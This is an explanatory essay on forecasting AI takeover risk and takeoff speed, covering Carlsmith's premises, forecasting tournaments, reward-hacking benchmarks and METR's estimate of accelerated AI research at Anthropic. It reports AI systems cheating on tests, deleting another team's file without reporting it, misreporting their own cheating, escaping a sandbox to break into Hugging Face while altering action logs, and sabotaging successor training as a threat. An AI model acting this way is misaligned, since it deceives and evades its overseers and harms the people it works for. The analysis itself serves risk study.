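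Other researchers have tried to model training more realistically. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar showed that an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation if training leaves it with one of the many goals consistent with its past rewards. Their result still requires simplifying assumptions about which of those goals the agent learns, which nobody can yet predict.

The theorems show that an AI could have a reason to avoid shutdown even if nobody built in a wish to survive or any hostility to people. This is a good reply to someone who thinks only a malicious AI could be dangerous, but it doesn't justify choosing one probability over another for Carlsmith's premises.

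However, Thorstad's own reassuring evidence is weak. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everybody tumours to speed up its research, and it answered no. But models' answers about their own conduct aren't reliable. When the UK AI Security Institute asked models about tests in which they had tried to cheat, the models did not consistently admit to it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

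### Experts and superforecasters

Forecasters can also skip the premises and estimate the risk directly. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 80 experts on various risks and 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. They made forecasts, exchanged arguments over several months and could earn money for being persuasive.

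| Median forecast for 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |

The debate barely narrowed the gap between the experts' estimates and the superforecasters'. We can't assume that the truth lies in between, because each group has a weakness. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to become experts on its dangers. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled within months or a few years, often with many similar cases to learn from.

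These figures also aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's. Tournament participants estimated the probability of extinction by 2100, while Carlsmith's estimate covers only the period to 2070 but includes outcomes in which people survive without any control over their future.

The institute then brought together 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical, to find out what would change their minds. In the study, published in 2024, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would shift their forecasts. The answer to one of the best questions they found was expected to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one. So most of their disagreement was about things that neither group expected to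 learn soon.

### What present measurements can inform

We already have evidence for Carlsmith's first two premises. AI can finish programming tasks that take skilled people several days, and Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80 per cent of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026, so the incentive to build capable agents is hardly in doubt. If we treat both premises as certain and keep Carlsmith's probabilities for the others, the product of the probabilities rises from 5 to about 10 per cent. Evidence about AI progress can raise it further only by changing the probabilities of the later premises.

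For the third premise, the closest thing to a measurement is how often AI systems misbehave in tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, includes a test of reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to appear successful without properly doing the job. The test has 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. In one, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives most of these results:

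| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost eighty times the lowest. The figures are uncertain (the interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1 per cent, runs from 1.2 to 7.8), but this uncertainty is too small to explain such large differences.

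The results support both sides of the argument about alignment. Two companies have reduced cheating to a few per cent, and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated much less often than Claude Opus 5, so making AI more capable doesn't inevitably lead to this kind of misbehaviour. But the third premise is about whether flawed systems still look worth deploying, and a developer evidently thought a model that cheats in more than half of these tests was. The fourth premise requires only that some systems seek power, so one careful developer can't make it false.

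Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. In Kouremetis (2026), *Every Model Cheats*, 22 models attempted cybersecurity problems. Stronger warnings reduced cheating from 33 per cent of attempts to 8.5 per cent, although four models cheated more often after a warning. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from the UK institute's cybersecurity tests, including 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 9.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. We can't combine these rates with Gray Swan's figures to get a trend, because the tasks and definitions of cheating differ.

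A news headline about the tracker, in Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, extends the concern to "settings where the stakes are higher". There is some evidence for this. Faisal cites Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been working separately on a cybersecurity test got onto the internet, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of their actions. They gained unauthorized access because it helped them score well, which is a small-scale example of instrumental convergence.

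To estimate the probability of a takeover from a cheating rate, we would also need to know how often a model that cheats in tests cheats in real work, how often such a model would seek lasting power over people, whether its successors would behave the same way, and whether they would succeed against people and other AI systems trying to stop them. Nobody has measured any of these. The July incident comes closest to Carlsmith's fourth premise, but that premise requires over a trillion dollars in damage.

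Tests are also poor at ruling out rare events, which matters because an attempted takeover might need to succeed only once. If a model never cheated in 1,000 independent runs, its true rate of cheating could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 cases in a million tasks.

### How takeoff speed changes the estimate

Chan and colleagues don't estimate the probability of a catastrophe, but they describe three ways in which an intelligence explosion would increase the risk:

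- Society would have less time to adapt. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, for example, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine.
- People would have less oversight of AI research. They could lose the expertise needed to notice problems, and a misaligned AI could sabotage the training of its successors.
- Whoever controlled the most advanced AI could turn a small lead into a decisive one, which would weaken the checks that states, companies and branches of government place on one another.

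They also mention effects that could lower the risk. AI could speed up safety research, and rivals might catch up quickly enough to preserve a balance of power. AI might also become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics, long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time.

In Carlsmith's argument, these effects mostly change the probabilities of the third and fifth premises. The table below uses invented probabilities for those two and keeps his for the other four.

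| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Safe AI is much harder to build | 60% | 30% |
| Humanity permanently loses control | 70% | 25% |
| Chance of catastrophe, with all six premises | 13.5% | 2.4% |

If a fast takeoff has a one-in-three chance, the average probability of each premise is 40 per cent, as in Carlsmith's estimate. But the overall chance of catastrophe is 6.1 per cent, higher than his 5.1, because the two problems tend to occur together. Davidson and Houlden's simulation gives a 57 per cent chance of three years of progress in one year. Using that as the chance of a fast takeoff raises the chance of catastrophe to 8.7 per cent. In this example, changing the probability of a fast takeoff can change the risk by at most a factor of about six, and most of that difference comes from the invented numbers in the first two rows.

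Some people's estimates depend more on takeoff speed than others'. Soares told Carlsmith that he doesn't rely heavily on AI speeding up AI research before the first dangerous systems exist. He expects those systems to be dangerous enough without that speedup, though he thinks recursive self-improvement could quickly make matters worse once people had lost control of one. A slower takeoff would therefore reassure him much less than someone who expects society to notice early failures and respond to them.

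Takeoff speed also affects how useful measurements would be. Gray Swan tested GPT-6.2 Astra within weeks of its release in November 2026. If companies built several generations of AI in that time, public test results would describe systems they had already replaced, and the AI doing the research might never have been tested by outsiders.

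## Comparing forecasts with what happened

Most of the events these models forecast are still in the future. But a simulation that starts in 2025 and ends with superintelligence also implies figures for 2025 and 2026, such as test scores, company revenues and the speed of AI research. Forecasters can now compare some of those figures with the actual results.

### Grading AI 2027

The scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published as *AI 2027* contains many dated, numerical predictions. In February 2026, two of its authors marked the ones for 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, gave each quantity a pace, where 1 means that it moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, progress ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Individual results varied widely:

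| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| A leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Respondents to a separate survey made similar mistakes. They expected a SWE-bench score of 88 per cent by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81 per cent, and they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading companies by a factor of about two.

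The forecast of the time horizon could count as a success or a failure, depending on which version is used. The time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve the authors first published, which contained an error. AI's uplift to software research was behind the forecast, mainly because the authors had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025.

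The 65 per cent figure also depends on the averaging method. Averaging by category gives between 58 and 66 per cent. The individual predictions have a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent, though Lifland and Kokotajlo consider these worse indicators. In July 2026, after more data came in, they raised their preliminary overall figure to about 75 per cent.

In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, this transition would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and at 75 per cent, between about August 2027 and December 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected somewhat later dates, mid-2028 to mid-2030, because they thought growth in computing power and staff would slow.

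The authors graded their own predictions, and some of the qualitative ones are easy to satisfy. For instance, they judged that 2025 did bring personal assistants that could order a meal, but that few people used them. When they published the scenario, they called 2027 their most likely year, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the superhuman coder would arrive in about March 2028 instead of March 2027. That is close to Jurkovic's median at the time and about two years before Lifland's. Progress in 2025 was therefore no slower than the forecasters expected, even though it was slower than in their scenario.

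### What forecasters expected from automated research

A benchmark score or a company's revenue tests only the early part of a takeoff model. The later part depends on whether AI speeds up AI research. In a pilot study published in August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely it was that AI progress would triple in speed (METR, 2025). The study defined this as effective compute growing as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

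| Median chance of a threefold acceleration | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 20% | 8% |
| If AI does better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

METR concluded that seeing whether AI can do month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement between the experts and the superforecasters. The gap shrank, but only because the superforecasters changed their minds. The experts' median hardly moved, perhaps because they already expected AI to manage such projects, or because the median of eight people is a crude measure. Both groups thought they would learn little from superhuman scores on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day. Many participants expected AI to reach such scores by 2027 anyway.

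The groups disagreed much more about the consequences. They estimated the chances of events such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, or world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The experts' median was above 18 per cent for every event and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. The gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AI had reached human-level generality, while many superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit the effects.

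Eighteen people are too few to say much about forecasters in general, and METR warns that some answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The forecast is still open, because the last two-year period that could qualify covers 2027 and 2028. But it is a useful record of expectations just before the first good evidence was available, when even the experts gave a threefold acceleration only a one-in-five chance.

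### METR's assessment of Anthropic

That evidence came from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an investigation that lasted from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the investigators did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

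The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The new rate is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

The result depends on the method, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It suggested that this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

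Including recent unreleased internal models also raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, these models make it hard to maintain that Claude Mythos was a single large step and that the underlying pace hadn't changed, which one could argue from public models alone.

METR then guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" 80 per cent. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. Researchers described "signs of life", but AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, so the claim is that people work much faster with AI rather than that AI has replaced them.

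Readers can't check that guess. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and, according to METR, removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are also missing.

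The details a company leaves out can matter a great deal. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

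The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic reaches the threshold when capabilities improve at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed it by now. An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, so it can't show whether Anthropic has done so.

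### Other explanations for the acceleration

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that, judging by public scores, frontier progress had already doubled in speed once, in mid-to-late 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length. Nearly all of that acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's pace didn't change this way until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Each company has therefore sped up once, by about the same factor. Nobody credited coding agents with the first acceleration, because agents were too weak at the time, and nostalgebraist asks why the second should need a different explanation.

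The figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this account, since OpenAI's faster pace before October 2025 would raise the baseline. METR's view of late 2025 is also compatible with it. But METR's 80 per cent is about the current acceleration, and METR based it on evidence that nostalgebraist could not see.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, another outsider, redrew METR's graph in several ways. A jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also matches the points quite well. This is still a substantial acceleration, though smaller than 1.9.

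More data should help distinguish these explanations. A one-off change in training methods would leave Anthropic at its new pace, as apparently happened with OpenAI after 2024. A strengthening feedback loop should push growth well above 29 points a year.

### From 1.9 to 1.7, and to individual researchers

To compare METR's finding with a takeoff model, a forecaster has to separate AI's contribution from everything else. If AI caused a share s of the extra speed,

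speed-up due to AI = 1 + s × (total speed-up − 1)

METR's central figures give 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7, which Lifland and colleagues also use in their November forecast. The table shows other combinations.

| Total speed-up | AI caused 50% | AI caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.45 | 1.7 |
| 2.8 (top of the interval) | 1.9 | 2.4 |

The calculation also combines figures from slightly different periods. The 1.9 is an average since October 2025, while the 80 per cent is for the end of that period, when METR thought AI mattered most.

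Speeding up overall progress this much requires a much larger uplift to researchers. Cotra estimates the uplift needed to double the pace of progress. Training compute is growing no faster than before, so all the extra speed has to come from better software. If software normally accounts for half of progress, it must improve three times as fast, because ½ + ½ × 3 = 2. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the software speed-up. Cotra puts that increase in labour at 4 to 9 times after allowing for uncertainty, then settles on about tenfold because faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelvefold with internal models.

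Cotra finds this agreement encouraging, but another estimate doesn't fit. Kwa put researchers' uplift in the second quarter of 2026 at about 2.5. On Cotra's assumptions, and without allowing for discoveries getting harder, that would make software improve about 1.6 times as fast and overall progress about 1.3 times as fast. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected overall progress to be 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast that year, so this is the top of his range. Either AI became several times more useful within a few months, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks, or labour and compute don't combine as they do in Cotra's simple formula.

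### The AI Futures Project's revision

The finding surprised the AI Futures Project, which had been revising its forecasts regularly. In April 2026, it moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In August, Lifland and colleagues added forecasts based on coding uplift and revenue, and wrote that these made them "somewhat more confident". Even the most aggressive version of their model, with Kokotajlo's settings, then gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November.

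They calculate that, by this measure, the world was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Nine months earlier, AI's uplift to research had been one of the measures on which the world was behind the scenario.

Their first response was to keep the model and all its parameter ranges, but use only the runs in which AI's contribution matched METR's estimate. In those runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. In the typical run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 moved the median date later, because most of the runs that reached 1.7 by November had been growing faster than a rise from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November.

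They also tried several simpler methods, most of which leave out any further acceleration from automation.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Filtered simulations, matching November only | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Research uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
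| Uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 |

The first of the two dates for uplift per ECI point assumes that AI gave no meaningful help a year earlier, and the second assumes that what Anthropic's staff reported is accurate. Nearly every row depends on data about Anthropic, much of it from the company itself, so an error in its figures could move most of the dates together.

In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. By 10 November, all the authors thought one would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually everything before 2028. Others moved in the same direction. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who proposed the definition of a slow takeoff in 2018, now thinks an AI takeover is possible within six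 to twelve months. It also notes that many sceptics remain.

Lifland and colleagues checked both the parameters and the equations for the source of the error. One of their main candidates concerns coding by AI close to the level of an Automated Coder. They call the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion.

### Wrong numbers or wrong equations

A miss like the one in November could come from bad parameter values, bad equations or a bad measurement. Filtering can correct only the parameter values, because every run uses the same equations and the filter assumes the measured 1.7 is correct. Fewer than 400 of 10,000 runs with Kokotajlo's settings would reach 1.7 by November 2026. Those runs reach it because they drew unusually favourable parameter values, such as AI with good research taste, and the same values also make progress fast in the next year. If the miss were caused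 by something outside the model, such as Anthropic's late adoption of large-scale reasoning training, the runs that pass the filter would match the present but still be wrong about 2027.

An invented example gives a sense of how much trust the equations should lose. Suppose somebody had been 80 per cent confident in the model, which gave the result a 4 per cent chance, and had put the other 20 per cent on a rival that gave it 30 per cent. After the result, confidence in the model should fall to

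0.8 × 0.04 / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 35 per cent

Filtering alone leaves this confidence at 100 per cent. METR says it is quite possible that its measurement is wrong, and allowing for that would make the fall smaller.

Tom Davidson takes a different approach in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026). He divides the feedback loop into links and considers what the finding implies for each:

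- From more capable AI to more research labour. A moderate rise in the ECI brought a large increase in labour, so this link is much stronger than he had thought.
- From more labour to more research effort. Progress sped up without faster growth in compute, so a shortage of compute has not yet held it back much. It still might later.
- From more effort to more capable AI. Some of the recent progress may have come from easier discoveries, as with reinforcement learning, so this link looks a little stronger.

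Davidson says that anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should put more weight on the last link, because something must have caused it. He became much more confident that AI research would be automated early, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. A model's forecast of when automation arrives can be badly wrong even if its forecast of what follows is right.

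The second link can be used to test an equation roughly. If software supplies half of normal progress, a 1.7-fold overall speed-up means that software is improving 2.4 times as fast. With equal weights on labour and compute, an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them lets software progress at most double, which is inconsistent with METR's central figures. An elasticity of 0.9 raises the limit to about 500-fold, well above those figures. But with METR's 1.4-fold speed-up for all developers, AI's contribution is about 1.3-fold and software improves only 1.6 times as fast, which is consistent even with an elasticity of 0.5. The most useful structural conclusion, that 0.5 is too low, therefore depends on which of METR's analyses one believes.

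Refitting a model after a surprise is ordinary scientific practice, and ignoring METR's finding would be worse. It becomes a way to avoid being proved wrong when the new version could fit whatever happens next. The November revision avoids this problem because its dates are close enough to check soon. If the end of 2027 passes without a Superhuman AI Researcher and without a slowdown, the authors will have been wrong about something they called likely. However, a slowdown could leave the forecast untested, and Anthropic's chief executive called for one in September.

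The forecasters had improved their model and felt more confident when they made the August forecast, but within three months they saw a result that was very unlikely under that forecast. They would learn more from the next measurement if they published a probability for it beforehand, along with the equations and parameters used to calculate that probability.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can refit the trend in public models, as nostalgebraist and dprkay did, but they can't check the scores of unreleased models or AI's share of the acceleration. METR disclosed other limits on its work. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also notes that it could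 lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

Cunningham and colleagues list figures that AI companies could measure and, they believe, feasibly publish. They think the biggest unknowns are how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, how the companies divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI, and how much AI contributes directly.

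| Figure requested | Use in a model | What outsiders have now |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024 | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Estimates from 3-fold to 10-fold a year |
| Staff by seniority, with researchers separate from engineers | Growth in human research labour | Total headcount, growing 2- to 3-fold a year |
| Compute spent on experiments, by field and over time | Whether experiments hold back automated research | Rough shares for a few companies |
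| Compute spent on running AI for research | Growth in AI research labour | No spending figures |
| Total yearly research spending, with an index of input prices | A second measure of research effort | Compute spending for several companies, but no trend |
| Share of technical advances that AI produced | AI's direct contribution | Mostly staff surveys |

They suggest also recording which kinds of algorithms AI improves most, since progress that relies on a few easily tested kinds may soon run out.

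These figures would let outsiders estimate AI's share themselves. They could use training compute and capability scores to work out how fast algorithmic efficiency grew before and after October 2025, then use staff numbers and experiment compute to see how much of the change came from ordinary growth in research effort. AI could account for at most the remainder, which would also include better data, new training methods and luck.
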